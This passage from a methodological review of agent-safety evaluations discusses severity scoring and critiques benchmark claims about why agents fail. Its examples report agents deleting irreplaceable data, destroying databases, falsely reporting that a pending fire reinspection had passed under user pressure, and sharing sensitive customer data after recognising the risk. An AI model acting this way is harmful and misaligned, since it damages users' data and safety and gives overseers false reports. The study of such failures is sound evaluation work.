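The incremental validity of the failure label is e(X) − e(X, F), and that of the harm label is e(X) − e(X, H). The fourth forecast, which uses both labels, shows whether they overlap. If each label reduces the error on its own but e(X, F, H) is no lower than e(X, F) or e(X, H), the labels carry the same information and the team can use whichever is easier to record. If e(X, F, H) is clearly the lowest of the four errors, the team should keep both.

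Models that use one label and nothing else are also worth fitting, because the four forecasts don't show how well each label would predict harm severity in old logs that contain little other information.

If the base forecast leaves out something the team could easily have recorded, such as whether the agent had write access, a label may seem predictive only because it stands in for that missing fact. The base forecast also can't include the identity of the task, because a new task has no past results. It has to use traits that a new task would also have, such as the department, the amount of money at stake and whether a backup exists.

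Tasks will still differ in ways that those traits don't capture. When several runs share a task, Syiem and Velloso recommend a mixed version of the model, which gives each task its own shift in η and estimates how widely the shifts vary. A forecast for a new task should average the predictions over that whole range of shifts, because setting the shift to zero treats every new task as typical and makes the forecasts too confident. According to *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023), the usual R function for mixed ordinal models could not predict probabilities, its predecessor could do so only with the shift at zero, and models with random effects often failed to converge. A Bayesian model is one way to avoid these problems.

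### When a label matters at only one level

The basic ordinal model assumes that a label multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cutpoint, so a failure mode that doubles the odds of L3 or worse must also double the odds of L5. This assumption could easily be wrong. Acting without confirmation might turn many recoverable losses into permanent ones without changing how often the agent gives an outsider access.

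Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, argues that the model usually remains a good summary when the assumption fails, because it estimates a kind of average effect. In one example, 219 cancer patients have their nausea graded from 0 to 5. The model estimates that the drug cisplatin multiplies the odds of worse nausea by about 2.5, but in the example's counts, it multiplies the odds of the worst grade by only about 1.4. Harrell also warns that a treatment in a medical trial can look beneficial overall and still increase mortality.

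Since release decisions depend on the worst runs, a team should check the effect at the top cutpoint separately. It can use a partial version of the model, which lets some effects differ between cutpoints. *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (2020) notes that this version includes the basic model as a special case, so a team can start with the basic model and let effects differ where the data require it. Estimating the extra effects requires more data, so with few severe runs it is better to let effects differ for only a few broad groups of labels.

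### Scoring the forecasts

The *ranked probability score* measures how far a forecast was from the grade that a run received. For K severity levels, it is

RPS = [1/(K − 1)] × Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

The sum runs over the K − 1 cutoffs between levels. Pₖ is the forecast probability that the run is at level k or below, and Oₖ is 1 if it was and 0 if not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. The team averages the scores across runs.

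The ranked probability score penalises a forecast less when it puts probability on a class close to the true one than on a distant one. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) illustrates this with three ordered classes, which could be L2, L3 and L4. If a run is L2, two forecasts might both give L2 a probability of 25%, with one putting the other 75% on L3 and the other putting it on L4. The Brier score and the logarithmic score, two common measures that ignore order, penalise both forecasts equally. The ranked probability score is 0.28 for the first and 0.56 for the second.

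The score is also *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs (*Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, 2026). Counting how often the most likely grade was right lacks this property, because it gives no credit for distinguishing a run with a 5% chance of disaster from one with a 30% chance if L2 is the most likely grade for both.

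With only two levels, the ranked probability score is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event (*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, 2026). If the shares of severe runs in the 200-run example hold on new runs, the average scores are as follows.

| What the forecaster knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the overall share of severe runs | 0.244 |
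| Harm category | 0.240 |
| Failure mode | 0.206 |
| Tool | 0.139 |
| Tool and either label, or both | 0.139 |

With no other information, the failure label predicts severity clearly better than the harm label, but neither label improves the prediction once the tool is known.

This score may improve only slightly even when a label matters. Suppose that among runs with irreversible tools, failure A is severe 80% of the time and failure B 55% of the time, while the other rates stay the same. Knowing the failure mode as well as the tool then improves the score by only 0.005, from 0.139 to 0.134, despite the gap of 25 percentage points. The gain is small partly because only 20 of the 100 runs with irreversible tools have failure B.

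*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the ranked probability score and notes that different proper scores often rank two imperfect forecasts differently. All real forecasts of severity will be imperfect, so the team should choose its main score in advance and also report the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the grade that occurred.

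To score the forecasts on new tasks, the team can divide its tasks into five groups, fit the models on four, score them on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been scored once. All runs of a task must stay in the same group. Annotators still label the runs in the fifth group, because the forecasts depend on those labels, but the team must not use those runs' severity grades to fit the models.

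### Why longer lists fit better by chance

Adding any label to a regression improves its fit to the runs used for fitting, even if the label is meaningless. If severity has two values and 200 runs are labelled at random, 14 categories will explain about 6.5% of the variance in severity on average, and 10 categories about 4.5%. A comparison on the fitting data therefore favours failure modes because they have more categories.

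On new runs, the bias reverses and favors the shorter list. The model estimated each meaningless category's severity rate from only a few runs, so the rates are mostly noise. If the categories are equally common, this noise raises the error on new runs by about 6.5% for the list of 14 categories and 4.5% for the list of 10. Testing on new tasks therefore keeps a long list from looking better by chance, but can make it look worse because the sample was small.

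The best remedy is to pull the estimate for each category towards the overall average, and to pull harder when the category has few runs. For a simple severity rate, the adjusted estimate is

(nⱼ × mⱼ + k × m) / (nⱼ + k)

where nⱼ is the number of runs in category j, mⱼ is the severe share among them, m is the severe share overall and k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 20 and an overall share of 40%, a category with 4 severe runs out of 5 gets an estimate of 48%. A category with 64 severe runs out of 80 gets 72%, although the raw share is 80% in both. An ordinal regression can do the same with a penalty on the label effects. The team should choose the strength of the penalty using only the fitting tasks, by the same procedure for both labels. A category that never appears in the fitting tasks then gets an average forecast, which is sensible.

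Statisticians also compare models on the data used to fit them, correcting for the number of estimated effects. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding a label, and for a meaningless label it averages about 13 with 14 categories and 9 with 10. A team can use it to test whether either label improves on the base forecast, but not to test the failure forecast against the harm forecast, because neither model contains the other. The Akaike information criterion can compare them because it penalizes each model by two points per estimated effect, or 26 points for the failure modes and 18 for the harm categories. Neither method tests the forecasts on new tasks, so both are better as checks than as the main result.

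Merging categories until both lists are the same length is easier to explain, but it can still be unfair, because cutting 14 failure modes to 8 might lose much more information than cutting 10 harm categories to 8. Teams can use it as a second analysis if they decide on the merged lists in advance.

To learn how a meaningless label would have scored, the team can also shuffle the failure labels among runs that share a task, refit the model and record the error, repeating this a few hundred times. Shuffling preserves the number of categories and their frequencies in each task. If the real labels do no better than most of the shuffled ones, they probably contain no information about individual runs beyond what they reveal about the task. The team should do the same with the harm labels, although shuffling will change nothing in tasks where every run has the same harm label.

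Testing categories individually also raises the risk of false positives. If a team runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level, one for each failure mode, and none of the modes has any effect, it still has about a 51% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. *StereoTales* adjusts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results a team reports as significant.

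### Intervals that respect tasks

The difference between two forecasts needs an uncertainty interval. The number of runs overstates the evidence because runs of the same task often succeed or fail together, so ten of them can provide little more evidence than one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that answer the same questions in related groups. It works equally well for two forecasts of the same runs. Let d be the harm forecast's score on a run minus the failure forecast's score, so that a positive d favours failure modes, and let D be the average of d over all n runs. The standard error of D is

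SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over tasks of [ Σ over the task's runs of (d − D) ]² )

Summing the differences within each task before squaring makes the standard error larger when runs of the same task err in the same direction. Miller found that clustered standard errors on three popular evaluations of language models were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. Using the differences d instead of separate intervals for the two forecasts usually gives a narrower interval, because runs with large errors under one forecast tend to have large errors under the other.

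Suppose a team has 40 tasks with five runs each, and D is 0.005. If the runs were independent and the standard error were 0.002, the 95% interval would be 0.001 to 0.009, and failure-mode labels would seem to predict severity better. If the differences within a task correlate at 0.5, the standard error is √3 times as large and the interval becomes −0.002 to 0.012, so the team can't tell which label predicts better.

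Even clustered intervals are too narrow when there are few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. Clustered intervals also fell short in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. They studied accuracy scores, not severity forecasts, but an interval that barely excludes zero is still weak evidence when a team has only 20 tasks.

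The formula also treats the fitted forecasts as fixed, although another sample of tasks would have produced different ones. To include this uncertainty, a team can draw whole tasks at random with replacement, refit all four models and redo the comparison, repeating the process several hundred times. If a task is drawn more than once, all its copies must stay in the same group, or the models will be tested on a task used to fit them.

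### Rare severe cases

The worst level on the scale will often have very few runs. In Owiredu-Ashley's trial, only one of 94 harmful episodes was L5. A regression can't estimate a separate cutpoint from one run, so the team should merge such a level with its neighbour before looking at the labels. It should also describe the level's individual cases in words.

Some failure modes will have no severe runs. An unpenalised regression may then estimate the chance of severe harm from those failure modes as zero. The usual interval for a proportion has the same problem, because its width is zero when the observed share is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For a failure mode with no severe runs out of 12, the Wilson interval goes from 0% to 24%. The team therefore can't rule out that almost a quarter of such failures are severe, even if the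 12 runs are independent.

The ranked probability score penalizes errors about rare disasters too lightly. If 1% of runs are catastrophic, a forecast that gives them zero probability scores only 0.0001 worse on average at that cutoff than one that correctly gives them 1%. The logarithmic score gives the same forecast an infinite penalty the first time a catastrophe occurs, which is a good reason to report both scores.

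The team should test the forecasts on all the runs, using one cutoff such as the probability of L4 or worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that testing only on the runs that turned out to be severe rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicts disaster every time would score perfectly. When the mild runs are included, that forecaster scores badly on them.

A team that cares mostly about the top of the scale can also give the upper cutoffs more weight in the ranked probability score. The score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on how the run turned out. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) discusses doubts that weighted scores are better than unweighted ones, but finds that they can be useful when only part of the range matters. The weights can change which label scores better, so the team has to set them before seeing the results.

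### What to report

A reader should be able to check the comparison without asking the team for more information. The write-up should include:

- the number of tasks, models and runs, with the number of runs left out and the reasons
- all three tables, with counts, and Cramér's V with and without the correction for chance
- who assigned each label and each severity grade, what they could see, and how often they agreed
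- the facts in the base forecast, and whether each was settled before the run or only during it
- the errors of all four forecasts on new tasks, and of the forecasts that use one label alone
- the differences between forecasts, with intervals clustered by task
- the logarithmic score and the result at the L4 cutoff
- the choices that the team fixed in advance, such as merged categories, weights and the main score.

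Agreement belongs on the list because a less reliable label may lose for that reason alone.

### Declaring a winner

Before seeing any results, the team should decide what difference is too small to matter. A margin of 0.003 might be reasonable for the agents in the 200-run example. In the version where failure A is more severe than failure B with irreversible tools, that margin corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points between the two failures. Other tasks will need other margins. A reviewer with time for fifty runs could base the margin on how many additional severe runs the top fifty would have to include to justify the extra labelling.

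| Result on new tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The interval for D excludes zero, D is at least 0.003 in either direction, and the better label clearly improves on the base forecast | That label wins |
| The whole interval for D lies between −0.003 and 0.003 | Tie |
| Anything else | No result |

A label "clearly improves" the forecast if the interval for its gain over the base forecast lies above zero. Without this condition, a useless label could rank higher just because the other label made the forecast worse.

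A tie can mean that both labels help predict severity equally well or that neither helps, and the team should state which. With enough data, the 200-run example would end in a tie because neither label helps, even though V was three times as large for failure modes.

The labels that predict severity better on the main score may do worse at the L4 cutoff. In that case, we should report which labels are better for each use, since declaring one overall winner would hide this more useful result. For example, harm categories might be better for estimating typical severity, and failure modes for finding the worst runs.

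The team with 40 tasks and a D of 0.005 has an inconclusive result, because its interval runs from −0.002 to 0.012. The team can't call the labels tied, since the interval includes differences well above the margin in favour of failure modes. Even if D were exactly zero, the team would need about 205 tasks with five runs each for the interval to fit inside the margin, assuming the runs vary as much in a larger study. Small studies can therefore find a large difference between the labels, but they can't show that the labels predict severity equally well.

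## Judging the claim that a few failure types account for most unsafe outcomes

Some papers on agent safety conclude that a few types of failure, or one underlying weakness such as lack of risk awareness, account for most of what goes wrong. If that is true, developers know what to fix first. But these failures do not necessarily do the most harm, because "account for" can mean three different things and only one of them concerns severity.

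### Share, risk and severity

For any type of failure, an evaluator can measure three quantities:

- *Share* is the proportion of unsafe runs that have this type of failure, or P(type | unsafe).
- *Risk* is the proportion of runs with this type of failure that turn out unsafe, or P(unsafe | type).
- *Severity* is how bad the unsafe runs of this type are, measured here by the proportion that are severe, or P(severe | unsafe, type).

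In a hypothetical example, a team checks 1,000 agent runs for three failure types. It finds exactly one type in each of 550 runs and none in the other 450, which are all safe.

| Habit | Runs | Unsafe runs | Severe runs | Share | Risk | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without confirmation | 400 | 100 | 5 | 62.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Trusts a false tool result | 50 | 40 | 4 | 25% | 80% | 10% |
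| Uses wrong tool parameters | 100 | 20 | 12 | 12.5% | 20% | 60% |

Each habit ranks highest on one measure. Acting without confirmation accounts for most of the unsafe runs but only 5 of the 21 severe ones. Wrong parameters account for 12 of the severe runs, despite having the smallest share and the lowest risk. A habit's number of severe runs equals its number of runs multiplied by its risk and severity, so a habit can have a large share only because it is common.

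The team can calculate risk only because it also recorded the habits in safe runs. If annotators label failures only in unsafe runs, as they do for *ATBench*, every failure type has a risk of 100%. Quotas and other selection rules can also set a failure type's share of unsafe outcomes in advance.

If one failure mode accounted for nearly all unsafe runs, failure-mode labels would be worse at predicting severity. They would explain little of the variance in severity because those runs would all get the same forecast, as the example of quotas showed.

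### Ten failure modes in Agent-SafetyBench

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed source for the claim. That December, it tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases, with 250 in each of eight categories of risk, such as leaking data or causing physical harm. Most cases take place in simulated environments with working tools. The agents behaved safely in 38.5% of cases on average, and none did so in more than 60%. The agents ran on models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

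Zhang and colleagues also sorted the cases under ten failure modes. Agents had their lowest average safety score, 12.5%, where the expected failure was ignoring a known problem with a tool. For example, an email tool's description might warn that it adds offensive remarks to messages. Agents scored 18.1% where the expected failure was acting on incomplete information, such as emailing both Johns in the address book when the user asked them to email John.

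These scores measure each failure mode's risk, not its share of unsafe outcomes, but the shares can be calculated because each score is a percentage of a whole number of cases. For example, all 16 agents' scores for ignoring known tool problems are consistent with a total of 131 cases. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for five of the ten modes.

| Expected failure | Test cases | Average safety score | Share of all unsafe runs |
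|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring implicit or potential risks | 579 | 23.2% | 36.1% |
| Trusting tool results without checking | 358 | 37.5% | 18.2% |
| Acting on incomplete information | 257 | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Writing harmful content without using tools | 392 | 70.1% | 9.5% |
| Ignoring known problems with a tool | 131 | 12.5% | 9.3% |

The last two rows have the highest and the lowest safety scores of all ten modes, but almost the same share of unsafe runs. Ignoring implicit or potential risks, the mode closest to lack of risk awareness, has the largest share, but at 36% it is still well under half of unsafe runs. That share is large partly because the designers expected this failure in 29% of their cases. The shares overlap, since a case can have several expected failures.

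Zhang and colleagues labeled each test case with the failure modes they expected, and did not label how each agent actually failed in each run. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate, a tool returns a false figure of 50%, and a second tool could have revealed the error. The expected failures are not calling a necessary tool and trusting a result without checking it. If an agent invented a figure without calling either tool, the run would still count against those two modes.

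The paper's two "fundamental" defects, lack of robustness and lack of risk awareness, are further from the data than the ten modes because they are the researchers' summary of the pattern across those modes. The researchers give ordering the wrong quantity as an example of poor robustness and switching off every alarm as an example of poor risk awareness. The distinction is sensible, but they did not count how many unsafe runs belonged to each defect, and many runs would be hard to place. For example, an agent that emails both Johns could be using the tool clumsily or failing to see that the message might reach the wrong person.

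A small model, trained on 4,000 runs that people had labelled, classified each run only as safe or unsafe, so the results don't account for severity. It was right on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs. The paper's examples of unsafe runs include sending a meeting notice to an extra person named John and failing to call the fire brigade to a burning building, and the two count equally.

In an experiment that bears on awareness, Zhang and colleagues added a prompt that listed the ten failure modes and told the agent to avoid them, then tried a longer version with explanations and examples. Neither prompt helped weaker agents such as Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o became somewhat safer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 59.4% without a prompt, stayed below 70% even with the longer one. If the agents had only needed a reminder that such dangers exist, the improvement should have been larger. But a general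 warning doesn't identify the danger in a particular case, so an agent could read the list and still not notice that an alarm protects an occupied building.

### Four causes in ForesightSafety-SAGE

The most striking recent figure comes from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, published in June 2026, in which four causes covered 143 of 170 unsafe episodes, or 84%. In each episode, a simulated user puts pressure on the agent for up to four turns, often by citing a deadline. The four causes were:

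- weak authority reasoning, such as treating silence or a pending approval as permission (48 episodes)
- giving in to the simulated user's pressure (40)
- misinterpreting the context, for example by reading a question as an instruction (29)
- insufficient reasoning about consequences (26).

The 84% figure is at least based on a count of causes that analysts assigned to actual runs, and *Agent-SafetyBench* has no such count. The analysts read each record to find the first unsafe decision, the boundary it crossed and what the agent should have done instead. They used at least seven causes. If all had been equally common, any four would have covered at most 57% of the episodes, so the 84% shows some concentration, but less than it first suggests.

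How the 170 episodes were chosen is a bigger problem. The full evaluation ran 12 agents through 25,728 episodes and judged about 47% of them unsafe, so the analysis covers little more than 1% of the unsafe episodes. The paper gives no sampling rule, and the sample is clearly not proportional to each agent's share of unsafe episodes. Of the 170 episodes, 50 (29%) came from Llama-3.3-70B and two came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 agents faced the same number of episodes and Llama's unsafe rate was a little over 80%, so a random sample of unsafe episodes would have drawn about 15% from Llama.

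The mix of scenarios matters even more, because the scenario type largely determines the cause. Misinterpreted context was the cause in all 19 episodes from scenarios designed to make the agent misread the user's intent, and weak authority reasoning was the cause in all ten from scenarios about expanding the agent's own permissions. Guessing the most common cause for each scenario type would give the right answer for 132 of the 170 episodes, or 78%. A different mix would have produced a different ranking of causes. By one judge's scores, episodes from the misread-intent scenarios were about 5% of the unsafe episodes in the full evaluation, but they make up 11% of the analysed sample.

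For these reasons, the 84% applies only to the episodes analyzed, not to agents in general. It also doesn't support the idea that lack of risk awareness causes most failures. The closest of the four causes, insufficient reasoning about consequences, covers 15% of the episodes. An analyst could argue that an agent that misreads its context is also unaware of the risk, but by that definition almost any mistake would qualify.

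The same evaluation tested the effect of an explicit safety reminder. One set of instructions allowed the agent to work independently within normal operations. The other strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations and required the agent to pay attention to the safety risks of its own actions. The reminder made most agents safer, but it helped less in scenarios with misleading information or long chains of steps. Part of the improvement may well come from greater attention to risk, but the reminder also changed what the agent was allowed to do, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the prohibition.

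### When the unsafe act is the only evidence

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of test and similarly concludes that agents are not aware enough of risks during complex tasks with many steps. Its 1,312 tasks take place in working websites, Android phones and simulated robots, and it records both whether the agent finished the task and whether it triggered a risk. None of the 13 agents safely completed more than about 35% of its tasks. As a household planner, GPT-5 finished 66% of its tasks, but in 41% of all tasks it succeeded while also doing something unsafe.

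The evidence for this is a breakdown of safety rates by website and type of risk. Agents did worst in an online store's content management system, where confidential information is common, and they were prone to posting false or unauthorised material on forums. The breakdown shows where agents behave unsafely, but the analysis does not separately measure whether they noticed the danger. The evaluation also excluded cases in which an agent showed a risky intention but changed nothing in the environment.

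Safety rates are a poor substitute for a measure of whether agents are aware of danger, because ability affects them too. On Android phones, the agent AutoGLM completed under 3% of its tasks but was safe in 42%, and Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that agents often failed too early to trigger the risk. AutoGLM's safety rate therefore does not show that it was aware of the danger, just as an unsafe act does not show that an agent was unaware.

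The same difficulty arises with the household planners, for which the study checked some safety conditions during the task and others at the end. One Qwen model satisfied 74% of the final conditions but only 9% of those checked during the task. It may have failed to recognise the dangers in the intermediate steps, recognised them but lacked a plan that avoided them, or treated the final state as the only thing that mattered.

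The claim is circular if evaluators conclude that an agent was unaware of a risk because it acted unsafely. Lack of awareness will then account for nearly all unsafe actions, whatever the agents were like, so the claim can't fail and doesn't explain anything. To test it, evaluators need a sign of awareness that doesn't depend on the action and that could show awareness in some unsafe runs and unawareness in some safe ones.

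The disk-space run from earlier shows why the difference matters. The agent deletes the only copy of the survey data after reading an outdated note. It may never have considered that data could be lost, it may have considered this and believed the note, or it may have known the note was unreliable and decided that freeing up space was more important. The log of its actions is identical in all three cases. A warning might help in the first case, and requiring the agent to check for backups would help in the second. In the third, the agent needs different priorities or fewer permissions.

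A case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* has the same ambiguity. An agent handling a building permit looks up the inspection records, which show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. After two more messages urging it to hurry, it states that all inspections have passed and closes the permit. The agent had the information it needed, but we can't tell from its actions alone whether it overlooked the pending reinspection or ignored it.

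### Grading recognition separately from the action

*AURA-Eval*, which Shang and colleagues published in September 2026, comes much closer to a proper test. As in their other comparisons, a model receives the record of an agent's work up to a decision point and writes the agent's next thought and action. Three language models judge how far the thought recognises the risk without seeing the action, and separately judge whether the action is safe without seeing the thought.

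The recognition scale has four levels, adapted from a theory of how people such as pilots keep track of a changing situation. The thoughts in the table are invented examples of how an agent might reason in the disk-space run.

| Level | What the thought contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | No recognition of risk | "This folder is the largest, so I will delete it." |
| D1 | A mention of the risky fact, but not as a concern | "The folder has no listed backup. Deleting it now." |
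| D2 | A judgement that the fact is a reason for concern | "With no listed backup, this deletion is risky." |
| D3 | A specific prediction of what could happen | "Deleting this will permanently destroy the survey data." |

The clearest results come from cases in which the agent could not do what the user asked without causing the harm, so the safe response was to stop, ask or suggest something else. When frontier models showed no recognition (D0), they acted unsafely in 64% to 77% of these cases. Merely mentioning the risky fact (D1) did not help, with unsafe rates of 75% to 95% that matched or exceeded those at D0 for several models. At D2, frontier models' unsafe rates fell by 33 to 67 percentage points. They were a further 8 to 26 points lower when the models predicted a specific consequence (D3).

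This is good evidence that explicit concern about a risk goes together with safer actions, but weaker evidence that the concern causes them. An obvious danger may lead a model both to write about it and to avoid it. Comparing the levels also means comparing different cases, so the comparison has the same weakness as a failure label that mainly identifies dangerous tasks. Comparing repeated runs of each case would be a fairer test.

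Part of the drop at D2 also follows from the definitions. A thought can reach D2 if it uses the risky fact as a reason to pause, refuse or change course, while a thought that mentions the same fact and carries on stays at D1. An agent that writes "I should ask first" is therefore counted as recognizing the danger because it announced a safe action, which it will usually then take. The scale removes most, but not all, of this circularity. Counting only statements about the danger, and not intentions, would separate recognition from action more clearly.

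### How many unsafe actions lack recognition

The figures for individual models show why share and risk need separate treatment. The table covers the same cases, where there was no safe way to do what the user asked, and counts D2 and D3 as recognition. The last three columns are derived from the rates Shang and colleagues report.

| Model | Recognised the risk | Unsafe when it did | Unsafe when it did not | Share of unsafe actions without recognition |
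|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 56% | 88% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 49% | 83% | 85% |

When Claude Opus 4.6 did not recognise a risk, its action was three times as likely to be unsafe as when it did. But it recognised the risk so often that slightly more than half of its unsafe actions came after recognition. Qwen2.5 rarely recognised the risk, and 85% of its unsafe actions came without recognition. Lack of risk awareness therefore accounts for most of Qwen2.5's unsafe actions but not most of Claude Opus 4.6's, at least on this measure, although failing to recognise a risk was dangerous for both.

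Claude Opus 4.6 is the only one of the 20 models with a share below half. Still, if newer models recognise risks more often, a larger proportion of their remaining failures may be cases where they recognised the risk and went ahead. All of the models in the study are at least several months old, so their shares may not hold for current models.

Shang and colleagues looked more closely at two kinds of variation, one in which the action affected more people or files and one in which nobody could review it before it took effect. Of the 447 unsafe actions in these cases, pooled across models, 344 (77%) came without recognition, 99 (22%) came with it, and four had no grade.

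Recognizing a risk did little good if the agent carried out the request anyway. When models predicted a specific harm but still did what the user asked, 56% to 100% of their actions were unsafe, among models with enough such cases to report. Llama 3.1 8B acted unsafely about half of the time after predicting a specific consequence. For models like this, better recognition of risk would help but would still leave many unsafe actions.

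In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that most agents were less safe when a task could not be completed safely, and suggested that the agents were probably not aware enough of the risk. Shang and colleagues found the same gap for all 20 of their models, but their frontier models had explicitly recognised the risk in 62% to 79% of the cases without a safe path, so unawareness can't be the whole explanation. Acting safely in these cases also means not doing what the user asked, and agents may tend to comply even when they recognise the risk.

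### Whether written reasoning shows awareness

All of this assumes that a model's written thought shows what it has recognised. That is a reasonable starting point, but an agent can respond to a danger without writing about it, or write about a danger without this affecting what it does. Even at D0, frontier models acted safely in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases without a safe path. Some of these safe actions were probably luck, while others may reflect recognition that the model never wrote down.

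People also find the levels hard to apply. When three annotators graded 82 thoughts, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.51, compared with 0.76 for judging whether an action was safe. A panel of five model judges matched the human grade on 68% of the thoughts for which it reached a verdict. Shang and colleagues therefore use the recognition levels for diagnosis and base their main claims on the actions. Random grading errors of this size would normally make the difference between the levels look smaller than it is, so they are unlikely to explain the large drop at D2. The shares in the table above are less reliable because they depend on how many thoughts fall on each side of the line between D1 and D2.

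One experiment tested whether writing a thought affects the action. Four models repeated 150 of the cases with instructions to write only the action. The unsafe rate rose for all four, most for Llama 3.3 70B (from 42.0% to 52.7%) and least for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 19.4% to 20.0%). GPT-5.4 went from 17.3% to 22.0%. Writing the thought may therefore help some models act safely, but it can't be the only way they take risk into account, since most of their safe behaviour remained without it.

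In the most revealing example, a user asks the agent to check a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers for sensitive data before sharing it with a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models shown recognised the risk, and all eight responded safely, mostly by asking the user first. In a second version, the user approves the sharing in advance, describes the contents as standard marketing contact information and says that they will be unavailable. All nine models shared the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned privacy law first, but the other models mostly repeated the user's description and no longer treated the data as sensitive.

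Seven models called the file sensitive in the first version but not in the second, even though the file was the same, so they were able to recognise the risk. A grader who saw only the second version would record a failure to recognise it. But the models may have deferred to the user's judgement, or produced a justification for something they were going to do anyway. Teaching them more about privacy risks would probably not fix either problem.

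"Awareness" therefore combines at least three things: general knowledge that customer data is sensitive, recognition that a particular file contains such data, and use of that recognition in choosing what to do. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work that found gaps between these steps. A team can test the first by asking the model a general question, and the second by showing it the finished run and asking whether the action was risky. If the model answers both correctly but still acts unsafely, "lack of risk awareness" is the wrong label. For labels based only on written thoughts, "unacknowledged risk" would be more accurate because it describes what the annotator can see.

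### Whether unrecognised risks lead to worse harm

Failures without recognition could plausibly be worse than other failures or not, but these four studies can't show which, because none of them graded the severity of individual unsafe runs.

Failures in which an agent doesn't recognise the risk could be milder on average if agents notice grave dangers more easily. In one *AURA-Eval* case, a user asked an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. When a video editor with unsaved work was open, the agent noted the warning and clicked "shutdown anyway". When the computer was moving a database or processing patient records, the agent predicted the damage and waited. If this pattern is common, failure to recognise risk could account for most unsafe actions but a much smaller share of severe ones.

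But agents may be worse at noticing some of the things that make harm severe. When Shang and colleagues made the direct result of an action more harmful, for example by replacing a small payment with a large one, the models acted unsafely in 38% of cases on average. When they instead increased the number of people or files affected, the average was 57%, and the models took 78% of the unsafe actions without recognising the risk. The L0 to L6 scale is based on three properties, one of which is this scope. If agents tend to overlook how many people an action will affect, the failures they don't recognise could be more severe than the ones they do.

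Evaluators could use the existing data to test whether severity differs between recognition levels. *AURA-Eval* already contains thousands of actions, each with a recognition level and a safety verdict. Graders who had not seen the agent's thoughts could rate the severity of each unsafe action's effect, and evaluators could then compare the ratings between recognition levels within each case. The ratings would cover only potential severity, because *AURA-Eval* never carries out the actions.

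## What run-level studies show about failure type and severity

Five studies from 2026 ran agents and recorded how the agents went wrong, how bad the results were, or both. None appears to have a failure label, an outcome label and an independent severity grade for the same runs, so none can show which label predicts severity better. They do offer evidence on parts of the question, such as whether the most common mistakes are also the harmful ones.

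### Common mistakes and their causes

The largest set of labelled mistakes comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, published in September 2026. The paper covers 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and biology tasks, and provides a benchmark called TRAVERSE. People marked the steps where each software or terminal run went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the 6,967 mistakes into ten families and labelled each as an original error or a consequence of an earlier one. The table shows the four largest families. Its last column is calculated from the other figures.

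| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that were original errors | Original errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as a rejected or repeated command | 45.1% | 35% | about 1,100 |
| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% | about 770 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% | about 520 |
| Tool and environment, such as a missing setup step | 6.9% | 75% | about 360 |

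Action faults are common partly because one error can produce many of them. An agent that wrongly believes a file exists may issue five commands that fail, which counts as one reasoning fault and five action faults. The researchers conclude that reasoning and planning errors start failures, while action faults are mostly symptoms. The first mistake in each run supports this, since 46% of first mistakes were in reasoning or planning and 24% were in action. But the action family is so large that it still contains about a third of all original errors, more than any other family, and a team that dismissed action faults as symptoms would miss them.

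How severe a family of failures appears can depend on whether a study labels the first mistake in a run or the dominant one, because the two methods can attribute the same damage to different families.

A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed fairly well with the first on a mistake's family (kappa 0.66) and on whether the mistake was original (0.64), but poorly on its exact category (0.30). The researchers therefore draw conclusions about families rather than single categories. Both judges are Google models, so they might agree with each other more than with people.

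### Harm in runs that succeed

TRAVERSE also includes a safety audit of every run, including those that solved their task. For each suspicious action, a judge recorded its type and severity, whether the task required it, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 file overwrites, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. It rated most as high severity and 75% as irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged the risk.

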